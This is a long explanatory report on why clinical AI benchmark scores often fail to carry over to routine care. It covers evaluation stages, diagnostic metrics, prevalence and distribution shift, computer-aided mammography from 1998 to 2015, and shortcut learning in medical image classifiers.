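# How benchmark-to-deployment gaps distort estimates of clinical AI reliability

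## How clinical AI is tested and why a score may not carry over

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from medical data to detect disease, estimate a patient's risk or advise on care. Before clinicians rely on it, developers usually test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of cases or questions with reference answers. Deployment is use in routine care, where the output can affect patients. The benchmark-to-deployment gap is the difference between a system's performance on a benchmark and in deployment.

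In 2025 Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, a system of cooperating language-model agents, reached 85.5% accuracy on difficult published cases. Physicians working on such cases without their usual tools managed about 20%, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In hospital use, it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all inpatients, according to an earlier evaluation cited in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). The two systems do different jobs, so their figures can't be compared directly. But a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool needs results from hospital use, like those for the sepsis model, and it usually gets results from tests like Microsoft's.

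### The ladder of evidence

Several kinds of study lie between a score on stored cases and proof that patients benefit. The most basic is internal validation, in which developers test the model on patients they held back from training. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines it as testing on the population that supplied the training data. A good result shows that the model learned patterns that hold beyond the patients it trained on. It is weak evidence of how the model will perform at other hospitals, because the training and test data reflect the same scanners, record-keeping habits and referral routes.

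External validation tests a model on patients from other sites. Van Calster and colleagues also count patients from a later period or a different kind of clinic. This testing can expose a model that works only where it was developed. However, it usually still uses stored data that somebody has cleaned and completed, and no clinician is waiting for the answer.

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the system on live data and hides the output from the clinical team. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, notes that this stage can uncover missing or late inputs, risk estimates that are too high or too low, and types of patients the model cannot handle. A silent trial does not show what clinicians would do with the output. Practice also varies widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical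 artificial intelligence*, led by researchers at Adelaide University, found 75 such evaluations published from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for running them. Most reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true of the patients in that setting. A vendor's statement that a tool "passed a silent trial" may therefore mean little. Melissa McCradden, who co-authored the scoping review, would like these trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

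A silent trial is a prospective study, meaning that researchers fix the method first and then collect new cases as they arrive. In an interventional prospective study, clinicians also see the model's output. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to assess diagnostic models, points out that only this kind of study can measure how the output changes decisions and whether it causes harms such as alert fatigue or excessive trust in the model. Without a comparison group, however, a fall in deaths after the model is switched on could be due to a mild flu season or a new staffing rota.

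A randomized trial deals with that problem by randomly assigning patients, clinicians or whole hospitals to work with or without the tool. It gives the best estimate of the tool's effect, but only for the software version tested, the participating sites and the chosen endpoint. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found that 70 of 86 trials reported a positive result on their primary endpoint. This rate may be high partly because negative findings are seldom published, as Abulibdeh and colleagues note.

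A trial's choice of endpoint matters as much as its randomization. Process measures record what clinicians did or wrote, such as the minutes until a first dose of antibiotics, while patient outcomes record what happened to the patient, such as death, recovery or a missed cancer. Faster antibiotics may save lives, but a trial that measures only the time to treatment does not show that they do. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials behind all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by December 5, 2025, and could link 34 of them to a registered trial. The primary endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for benefit in 28 of those trials, a process measure in three, and a patient outcome in three.

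The count of three trials is probably too low. The search relied on automated literature searches and on trial numbers in FDA summaries, which would not include trials that started after authorization. It found only three trials for 1,059 radiology devices, whereas Stanford HAI counted 536 papers reporting prospective trials of imaging AI in 2025 alone, though many of those papers may concern models that never became products. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would cover about 2% of devices.

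The last stage of testing is monitoring the tool in use. Monitoring can catch a model whose performance slips as patients, equipment or treatment change, but without a comparison group it cannot show that patients are better off than they would be without the tool. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools come with a plan for such surveillance. Research is also concentrated in the early stages of testing. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes a 2025 review of more than 500 studies, of which nearly half tested models on exam-style questions and 5% used real patient data.

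### What the scores measure

When a system sorts patients into flagged and not flagged, four counts result. True positives (TP) are flagged patients who have the condition and false positives (FP) are flagged patients who do not. False negatives (FN) are patients with the condition whom the system missed, and true negatives (TN) are patients without it whom the system rightly left alone. Three measures follow:

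- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of patients with the condition who are flagged.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of patients without the condition who are not flagged.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

Van Calster and colleagues evaluate ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They use data from 894 women who were not in the model's training data, 434 of whom had cancer. If surgeons treat every estimate of 10% or more as high risk, ADNEX flags 578 women, 414 of them correctly, and misses 20 cancers. Its sensitivity is therefore 95% (414/434), its specificity 64% (296/460) and its PPV 72% (414/578). The 10% cut-off reflects a medical judgement that finding one cancer is worth up to nine unnecessarily extensive operations. A higher cut-off would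 spare some women surgery but miss more cancers.

All three figures depend on the cut-off, so researchers often also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not. It is the probability that the system scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91.

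A model can rank patients correctly and still misstate their risks. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. For example, about one in ten of the patients whom a model puts at 10% risk should have the condition. The same 894 women had 23% more cancers than the ADNEX risks added up to, so the model's risks were too low even though it ranked the women well. AUROC doesn't detect this kind of error. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the 10% cut-off and the model would flag none of the cancers.

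### The same test where disease is rare

Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Its developers tested it on a set in which half the patients were ill, a convenient way to collect enough cases. A clinic then uses it to screen patients, 1% of whom are ill. The counts for 10,000 patients in each setting are as follows.

| | Test set, 50% ill | Clinic, 1% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 5,000 | 100 |
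| Ill patients flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Patients who are well | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Well patients flagged (false alarms) | 500 | 990 |
| PPV | 90% | 8.3% |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With p for prevalence, the share of patients who are ill, the general formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

At p = 0.5, this gives 0.45/0.50, so nine in ten flags in the test set were right. At p = 0.01, it gives 0.009/0.108, so one in twelve flags in the clinic is right, even though the software hasn't changed.

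The AUROC stays the same because it compares one ill patient with one well patient, so it doesn't depend on how many of each the clinic sees. If the system gives only a flag or no flag, a random ill patient outranks a random well one when the system flags only the ill patient, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The two tie with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and counting each tie as half a win adds 0.09. The total is 0.90 at any prevalence. Plain accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, doesn't reveal the problem either. It is 90% in both columns, and a program that never flagged anybody would reach 99% in the clinic.

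Calibration breaks because a system that learned from the test set to print "90% risk" beside each flag would print the same figure in the clinic, where the true risk is 8.3%.

The example also favors the system by assuming that ill patients look alike in both places. In screening, disease tends to be earlier and milder. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, advise testing on consecutive real cases because clinical practice includes equivocal presentations as well as textbook ones. A system that finds 90% of obvious cases may find a smaller share of subtle ones, which would lower its sensitivity as well as its PPV.

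### Three ways the data can change

Prevalence is one of several things that can differ between a test set and a clinic. Write X for what the system receives about a patient, such as an image or a set of blood results, and Y for the outcome it should predict. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and it splits up in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(Y) × P(X given Y).

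A benchmark score measures performance under one joint distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and the one in deployment. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three forms of shift.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the probability of an outcome given those inputs, P(Y given X), stays the same. For example, a model that estimates fracture risk from age and bone density might be trained on women between 50 and 70, then used in a clinic where most patients are over 80. A woman of a given age and bone density has the same risk in either group, but the model may estimate risk poorly for an 85-year-old because its training data included no one that old. The clinic can detect this shift by comparing its patients' ages with those in the training data, without knowing who later broke a bone.

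Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X given Y) stays the same, as in the screening example. For example, software that recognizes whooping cough from recordings might be built in a quiet year and then used during an outbreak. More children have the disease, but their coughs sound the same as before. This shift can also show up without outcome labels, because the software starts flagging more recordings. However, more flags don't necessarily mean more disease, since a new microphone that made every cough sound harsher could cause the same increase.

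Concept drift is a change in P(Y given X) while P(X) stays the same. Imagine a model that predicts from discharge records which patients will return within 30 days, at a hospital that begins sending nurses to visit patients at home. The records look as they did before, and fewer patients come back. Since neither the inputs nor the predictions have changed, no check on them can reveal the problem. Only the outcomes can. (Label shift alters P(Y given X) as well, which is how a flag worth 90% became one worth 8.3%, but there the mix of inputs moves too and leaves a trace.)

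*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) tests ways to detect dataset shift without labels. The team resampled public collections of chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs to imitate changes in prevalence, scanner and patient mix. Comparing the model's outputs before and after was the best way to detect a change in prevalence. With 250 mammography exams, however, it detected only 25% of scanner changes, while nearly all the methods that compared image features detected at least 80%. To tell the causes apart, the team estimates the new prevalence, resamples the old data to match it, and attributes any remaining difference in the images to covariate shift. Correcting for a change in prevalence when the real cause is a new scanner can make calibration much worse.

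A shift in the data does not necessarily harm a model's performance, and checking whether it has requires outcome labels. Dolin and colleagues stress that in clinics these labels are often late, expensive or missing.

Whether a model's AUROC or its calibration changes at a new site depends partly on the task. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, argues that in diagnosis the disease causes the findings, so a new mix of patients typically changes P(Y), how common the disease is. AUROC then stays stable while calibration worsens. In prognosis, the patient's characteristics precede the outcome, so a new mix changes P(X), the distribution of those characteristics, and a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated while its AUROC changes. Consistent with this argument, AUROC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic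 ones across 1,170 external validations of cardiovascular models, but only 16 of those validations concerned diagnostic models, so the comparison is weak. The argument still gives a hospital reason not to be alarmed when a prognostic model's AUROC drops at a new site, and to investigate more closely when its calibration worsens.

### Errors in the benchmark and errors in the clinic

Some benchmark scores are too high even for the patient population tested. Data leakage occurs when the training data or inputs contain information that would not be available in use, or when test cases are not independent of the training cases. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a sepsis test whose records already show that the patient received antibiotics. Benchmark contamination occurs when the training data of a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text to produce text, contain benchmark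 questions or answers. Published case reports carry this risk, as does any benchmark after its public release.

A model's AUROC may also rise at a new site. Van Amsterdam notes that this can happen when patients' true risks lie further from 50%. Patients are easier to rank by risk in a general ward, where many are clearly healthy and a few are gravely ill, than in an intensive care unit where most have a risk near 50%.

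Performance figures from deployment can also be wrong, so they are not a reliable standard for correcting the benchmark. Hospitals lose track of patients. If doctors order a confirming test only for patients the system flagged, nobody counts the cases it missed, and its sensitivity looks higher than it is. When nobody has recorded the true diagnosis, analysts often use substitutes such as billing codes, which Dolin and colleagues warn can be noisy and can deteriorate over time. A wrong code can make a correct alert look like a false alarm, or a false alarm look like a correct alert.

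Using the system also changes the outcomes later used to judge it. If an alert leads to prompt treatment and the patient never develops the predicted complication, the records show a false alarm. It is worse when a model predicts that certain patients will do badly on a treatment, doctors therefore withhold it, and the patients do badly without it, because those predictions then count as correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) gives the conditions under which a deployed model can harm patients in this way and still do well at separating high-risk from low-risk patients.

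## 1998 to 2015: computer-aided mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image for a radiologist to check. CAD for mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen women for breast cancer, went from laboratory studies to most American clinics in about ten years. Large studies in those clinics then found no benefit. The evidence is unusually good because US researchers could link mammograms to cancer registries and count the cancers that radiologists missed as well as those they found.

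### How the marks worked and what supported them

The FDA approved its first computer-aided mammography system, the M1000 ImageChecker from the Californian company R2 Technology, on June 26, 1998, six months after receiving the application. An FDA press briefing (1998) describes how it worked. The machine scanned each film with a laser to make a digital copy, a computer searched the copy for signs of cancer, and a monitor showed the image with the suspicious areas marked. The radiologist first read the films in the usual way, then switched on the markers and checked the films again for any marked spots they had missed. The radiologist still decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

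Computer-aided mammography was meant to catch cancers that radiologists overlooked. The FDA estimated that for every 80 cancers found by routine screening, radiologists missed another 20, about half of them because they overlooked a visible sign. According to the briefing, detection with ImageChecker rose from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88, which would include most of the overlooked ones. The evidence came from the manufacturer's own studies of more than 40,000 mammograms.

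The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel* reported that an FDA advisory panel unanimously endorsed the ImageChecker. At the same meeting, FDA medical officer William Sacks said the device could mark 31–44% more potentially positive mammograms than radiologists would otherwise identify. Because few women who are screened have cancer, most of the additional women flagged would not have it.

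A rival product, iCAD's Second Look, won approval in January 2002. According to Innolitics' database of FDA records, the supporting evidence included an analysis of 327 women with cancer who had earlier screening mammograms. The analysis estimated how many cancers radiologists could have found sooner with the device. The estimate depends on the assumption that radiologists would have acted on the device's marks.

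Some early evidence also came from a working clinic. Timothy Freer followed 12,860 women for a year at a breast center in Plano, Texas, and reported 20% more cancers with CAD and no harm to recall rates, according to AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can’t escape CAD-enhanced mammography*. In this kind of study, the radiologist records a decision without the marks, then immediately views them and records another. The second reading can therefore only add to the cancers found in the first, unless the radiologist reverses a recall. A radiologist who knows the marks are coming may also do the first reading less carefully.

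Insurance payments did more than evidence to spread computer-aided detection (CAD). In 2001, radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report these figures in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* and put the national cost at more than $400 million a year.

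### What a reader study measures

Much of the early case for CAD rested on laboratory work, including reader studies, which compare radiologists' decisions with and without the software. A typical one has four steps:

1. Researchers collect mammograms from women whose outcome they know, and include far more cancers than a clinic would see.
2. Several radiologists read all the cases without marks and say which women they would recall.
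3. The radiologists read the same cases with marks.
4. The researchers compare the cancers found and the healthy women recalled under the two conditions.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a study of 19 radiologists and 120 cases. The cases included 31 interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds after radiologists had read a mammogram as negative. With CAD marks, the share of readings that the radiologists recalled rose from 32.2% to 42.1% for cancer cases and from 16.9% to 23.9% for cancer-free cases.

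The marks led to 58 more correct recalls and 118 more false ones, or about two false recalls for each additional cancer. If recall rates changed by the same amounts among 10,000 women at a screening clinic, of whom about 50 have cancer, the marks would lead to five more cancers being found and about 690 more false recalls, or roughly 140 for each additional cancer. Even this estimate favors CAD, because radiologists had already missed every cancer in the study, whereas many cancers in a clinic are easy to see without the software.

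High prevalence also changes how much attention a mark deserves. The software placed 340 marks on the 120 cases, and 18 of them, about one in 19, fell on a cancer. For ordinary screening, Lehman and colleagues calculated that if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic assumption, it would reveal one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women, among 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who sees that many false marks has good reason to dismiss the next one. Prevalence may also affect the reading itself. When Egglin and colleagues raised the share of lung angiograms showing a clot from 20% to 60%, readers' sensitivity rose from 60% to 75%.

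A false alarm in a reader study also harms nobody, whereas in a clinic it means more imaging for a healthy woman, sometimes a biopsy, and counts towards the radiologist's recall rate. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, note that under Australian standards, clinics should recall no more than 10% of women at a first screen and 5% at later ones. Readers in a laboratory have no such limits and can follow up any plausible mark. They also know researchers are watching their performance, so they may study each mark more closely than they would during a long clinic list.

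Not all reader studies favored CAD. In one by Taplin and colleagues, radiologists detected 63.2% of cancers without it and 62% with it, according to Patient Care. Sensitivity hardly changed for visible masses that the software marked, but it fell from 37.4% to 30.1% for those it didn't mark, which suggests that some radiologists took the absence of a mark as reassurance.

### The same radiologists in the laboratory and the clinic

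In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur, Bandos and colleagues directly tested whether radiologists read mammograms in the laboratory as they do in the clinic. Nine experienced radiologists each reread mammograms they had interpreted in the clinic, mixed with a common set that none of them had read. Both sets contained extra cancers. The team compared the radiologists' laboratory decisions with their original clinical ones.

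The radiologists performed better and differed less from one another in the clinic than in the laboratory, although many people would expect the opposite from a quiet room and a case set with many cancers. If radiologists working without CAD marks miss more cancers in the laboratory than they would in the clinic, CAD can mark more cancers that they would otherwise miss, and reader studies will overstate its benefit.

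However, Soh and colleagues point out that the radiologists in Gur's study had CAD only in the clinic, which may have helped them there. Soh's study matched test and clinic conditions more closely. Ten expert readers in New South Wales each reread 200 of their own past cases. Their scores tended to be higher in the test than in the clinic, although the differences in sensitivity were not statistically significant. Agreement between test and clinic, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.72 to 0.73 when readers could see each woman's earlier mammograms. A separate group who read one set twice under identical conditions reached only 0.77, so most of the disagreement was ordinary inconsistency.

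Even if a test set gets the group average roughly right, it may not show which radiologists read well. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, compared the test results of 83 US radiologists with their clinical records. The correlation was close to zero on sets with 30 cancers among 109 cases. On sets with 15 cancers that were harder to see, it was 0.46 for sensitivity and 0.24 for specificity, so test results matched clinical performance better when the set was more like screening. The direction of the laboratory effect remains unsettled and probably depends on the cases and on what information readers have. Nobody buying CAD could therefore have corrected the reader-study results by applying a standard discount.

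### Results from ordinary practice

In April 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published a study of CAD in community clinics in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It covered 222,135 women and 429,345 mammograms at 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* reported some of these details at the time. Seven facilities adopted CAD during those years, all using ImageChecker, so the team could compare screening before and after adoption. In an accompanying editorial, the radiologist Ferris Hall called the study the most comprehensive analysis of CAD in breast screening to date and its results surprising and disappointing, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*.

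In 2015, Lehman and colleagues published a larger study of newer, fully digital mammograms. They compared 625,625 examinations of 323,973 women, which 271 radiologists at 66 facilities read between 2003 and 2009.

| | Fenton, before CAD | Fenton, after CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 | 129,807 | 495,818 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
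| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recalls per 100 mammograms | 10.1 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 14.7 | 17.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In Fenton's study, CAD led to about three more recalls per 100 mammograms and 20% more biopsies, with almost no change in the number of cancers found. Across all 43 facilities, the AUROC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. The team estimated that clinics would recall about 157 women and perform 15 biopsies for each additional cancer that CAD detected. The 157 recalls are close to the 140 false alarms calculated above by applying the reader-study results to a screening population. Adjusting the laboratory data for prevalence could have predicted much of the gap between laboratory and clinical performance.

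The rise in sensitivity from 80.4% to 84.0% could easily have been due to chance, since only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. The study therefore could not rule out a useful benefit. Fenton's team calculated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms to reliably measure the effect on sensitivity.

Lehman's study came much closer to that size, and sensitivity was slightly lower with CAD. After adjustment for differences between the women, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was a gain of about one percentage point, compared with the gain of almost eight reported in the 1998 briefing. The additional recalls had also disappeared, perhaps because the software placed fewer false marks or radiologists had learned to ignore them.

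In both studies, clinics using CAD found more ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, although the increase was statistically significant only in Lehman's data. The software was good at spotting the specks of calcium that often accompany this condition. Finding it early may prevent some invasive cancers, but many cases grow slowly, and neither study found that clinics using CAD detected more invasive cancers.

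### How well the defense holds up

Defenders of CAD responded to Fenton's findings in part by arguing that the software had improved. Diagnostic Imaging reported that an update to R2's product marked 98% of microcalcifications and 86% of masses while placing 20% fewer marks. Those figures describe what the software marks but provide little information about what radiologists do with the marks. Lehman's data, which run to 2009, also show no benefit from the later generation of equipment.

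Another possible explanation was that radiologists need time to learn how to use the marks. Fenton's team excluded the first three months at each facility, and Lehman's team excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD. Neither exclusion improved the results.

A more serious objection is that these comparisons were observational. Clinics that buy CAD may differ from those that don't, and radiologists may have used it for more difficult mammograms. Fenton's before-and-after comparison controls for fixed differences between clinics, but not for other changes over the same years. Lehman and colleagues also analyzed 107 radiologists who had each read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. Comparing the same radiologists removes differences in skill, but the mammograms read with and without CAD may still have differed, and the team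 advised caution because this was a subgroup analysis. The result is reasonable evidence against a large benefit, but weak evidence that CAD caused radiologists to miss cancers.

Some of the favorable evidence had the same weakness. A retrospective, nonrandomized 2008 study led by Matthew Gromet found that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls, as AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reported. Lehman and colleagues cite a 2008 review of ten studies that found more recalls with CAD and no significant increase in cancers detected.

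The strongest evidence for CAD came from Britain, where two people normally read each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomized trial of 31,057 women that compared one reader using CAD with two readers without it. The single reader with CAD found about as many cancers as the pair and recalled slightly more women. This supported using CAD in place of a second reader. But the trial did not include a single reader working without CAD, so it could not show whether CAD would help in the United States, where one person usually read each mammogram.

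Both US studies also based sensitivity on cancers diagnosed within about a year, which could make a real benefit hard to see. Suppose radiologists find 80 of 100 such cancers, and CAD then reveals five more that would otherwise have surfaced two years later. Those five are added to both the cancers found and the total, so sensitivity rises only from 80% to 81% (85/105). But if CAD were finding cancers earlier, fewer women should have developed cancer between screens. Lehman and colleagues counted 0.76 such cancers per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.62 without. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign of the expected fall.

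Together, the replies allow for a small benefit in some clinics, or a larger one where CAD replaces a second reader, but they do not support the improvement that the FDA described in 1998. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) still expected CAD to become more important, provided that its designers dealt with several open problems. Clinics used CAD without waiting for those solutions, and by 2012 radiologists in the network that Lehman studied were using it on 83% of screening mammograms. Fenton responded to the 2015 results with a commentary, which The Hospitalist summarized under the title *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

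These findings concern a superseded technology, which *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* calls "traditional CAD". The software looked largely for features that engineers had specified in advance. Current mammography systems learn from large collections of images, can score a whole examination, and have been tested in their own randomized trials, so the figures from 1998 to 2015 do not measure how well the current systems work.

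## 2016 to 2022: image classifiers moved to new hospitals and clinics

With deep learning, engineers no longer choose which features the software uses. A deep neural network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable parameters. Developers run it on images that doctors have graded, compare its output with the doctors' grades, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many times over the whole collection. The finished network relies on whatever features of the images best predict the grades. These are often signs of disease, but the training procedure doesn't require them to be.

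### Specialist-level scores in 2016

The best-known early evidence that deep networks could match specialists came from Google. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 128,175 retinal photographs to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Fifty-four ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded the photographs. The network had to identify "referable" disease, which is serious enough to need closer follow-up than a yearly check. Panels of seven or eight ophthalmologists supplied the reference answers for two test sets, one from US screening sites and one from three French hospitals.

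The classifier's AUROC was 0.991 on the US set and 0.990 on the French one. At a cut-off meant for screening, its sensitivity was 97.5% and its specificity 93.4% on the US set, and the French figures were almost the same. The classifier therefore did well on the French set, which was the better external test because the US sites belonged to a screening network that had also supplied training images.

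These scores covered only photographs that the panels judged clear enough to grade, which excluded three of the 1,748 French images but 1,158 of the 9,946 American ones, or 12%. When the team kept the unclear US photographs and counted them as cases for referral, specificity at the screening cut-off fell from 93.4% to 84.0%, so the false-positive rate more than doubled. Gulshan and colleagues warned that they did not know which features the network used, and that further research was needed to establish whether it was practical in a clinic or improved care.

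### Recognizing the hospital instead of the disease

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without being a sign of the disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues showed how a hospital's identity can become a shortcut. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and kept X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana for external testing. The share of X-rays labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Many Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to leave the ward for an X-ray, and X-rays there were also labeled as pneumonia when the report mentioned it only as a possibility.

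The table gives the AUROC of each network on each test set.

| Training data | Internal test set | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | (internal) | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | (internal) | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The two networks trained on X-rays from a single hospital each did worse on X-rays from the other training hospital. Their smaller drops in Indiana could be due to chance, since only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had a clear drop in Indiana, from an AUC of 0.931 to 0.815.

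That network also scored far better on the combined test set than on either half of it. AUROC normally doesn't depend on prevalence, but it does when a test set mixes hospitals with high and low rates of the disease, because the hospital then predicts the disease. The team tested a rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, and it had an AUROC of 0.861.

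This figure follows from the test-set sizes and pneumonia rates. About 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. If someone draws one X-ray with pneumonia and one without at random, there is a 73% chance (0.92 × 0.80) that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. The rule ranks all such pairs correctly without using any medical information. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, so they tie and the pair counts as half. The total is about 0.86.

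A network can use this rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. The team trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai X-rays. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right were strong clues, but covering them would not have prevented identification. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in equipment, processing or file compression may leave traces across the whole image.

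The best evidence that networks exploited these traces comes from an experiment that varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. Each training set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUROC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 internally and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A developer choosing among the five versions by internal score would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) later reported a similar pattern in Covid-19 models, which had high accuracy on X-rays from familiar sources and poor accuracy on others.

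### Chest drains and ink marks

External validation can expose a shortcut that works only at the training hospitals, but it may miss one that works everywhere. The usual treatment for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) is a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network that was trained on the public NIH X-rays and had an AUROC of 0.87 for collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The radiologist then labeled every case in the test set for drains, and the network's AUROC turned out to be 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without.

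Four-fifths of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain, so the overall score mostly measured how well the network found patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The network was worst at finding untreated collapsed lungs, which can kill. Other hospitals use drains too, so testing the network on their stored X-rays might well have produced a similar overall score. Zech and colleagues had warned that models relying on common medical practice could generalize well and still have little clinical use.

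Oakden-Rayner's team used the term "hidden stratification" for the broader problem, in which one label covers several kinds of case that nobody has recorded separately, and the average conceals poor performance on some of them. This can happen even when a network hasn't learned a shortcut. A network for detecting hip fractures had an AUROC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of fractures, but only 90.0% of subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so missing a tenth of them hardly affected the total. A network for detecting abnormal bone and joint X-rays did much worse on degenerative joint disease than on other abnormalities, but the team thought this was unlikely to harm patients because the finding is seldom urgent or unexpected.

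Skin image classifiers can learn to use surgical ink as a shortcut for identifying melanoma. Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole before removing it, so ink may appear more often beside melanomas than beside harmless moles in training photographs. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested a melanoma network on the same lesions with and without ink. Specificity fell from 84% to 46% when the skin was marked. Cropping out the ink restored it, which is good evidence that the ink caused the false alarms. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* acknowledges a related risk in its own photographs, where surgeons might have outlined the thicker melanomas.

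### Google's retinopathy system in Thai clinics

Thailand aimed to screen 60% of its roughly 4.5 million patients with diabetes for retinopathy each year but had only about 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take ten weeks. Google's automated system was meant to return a result in under ten minutes. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk, 2018) had reported a test of a deep-learning algorithm on 25,326 images from the national screening program, but again only gradable ones.

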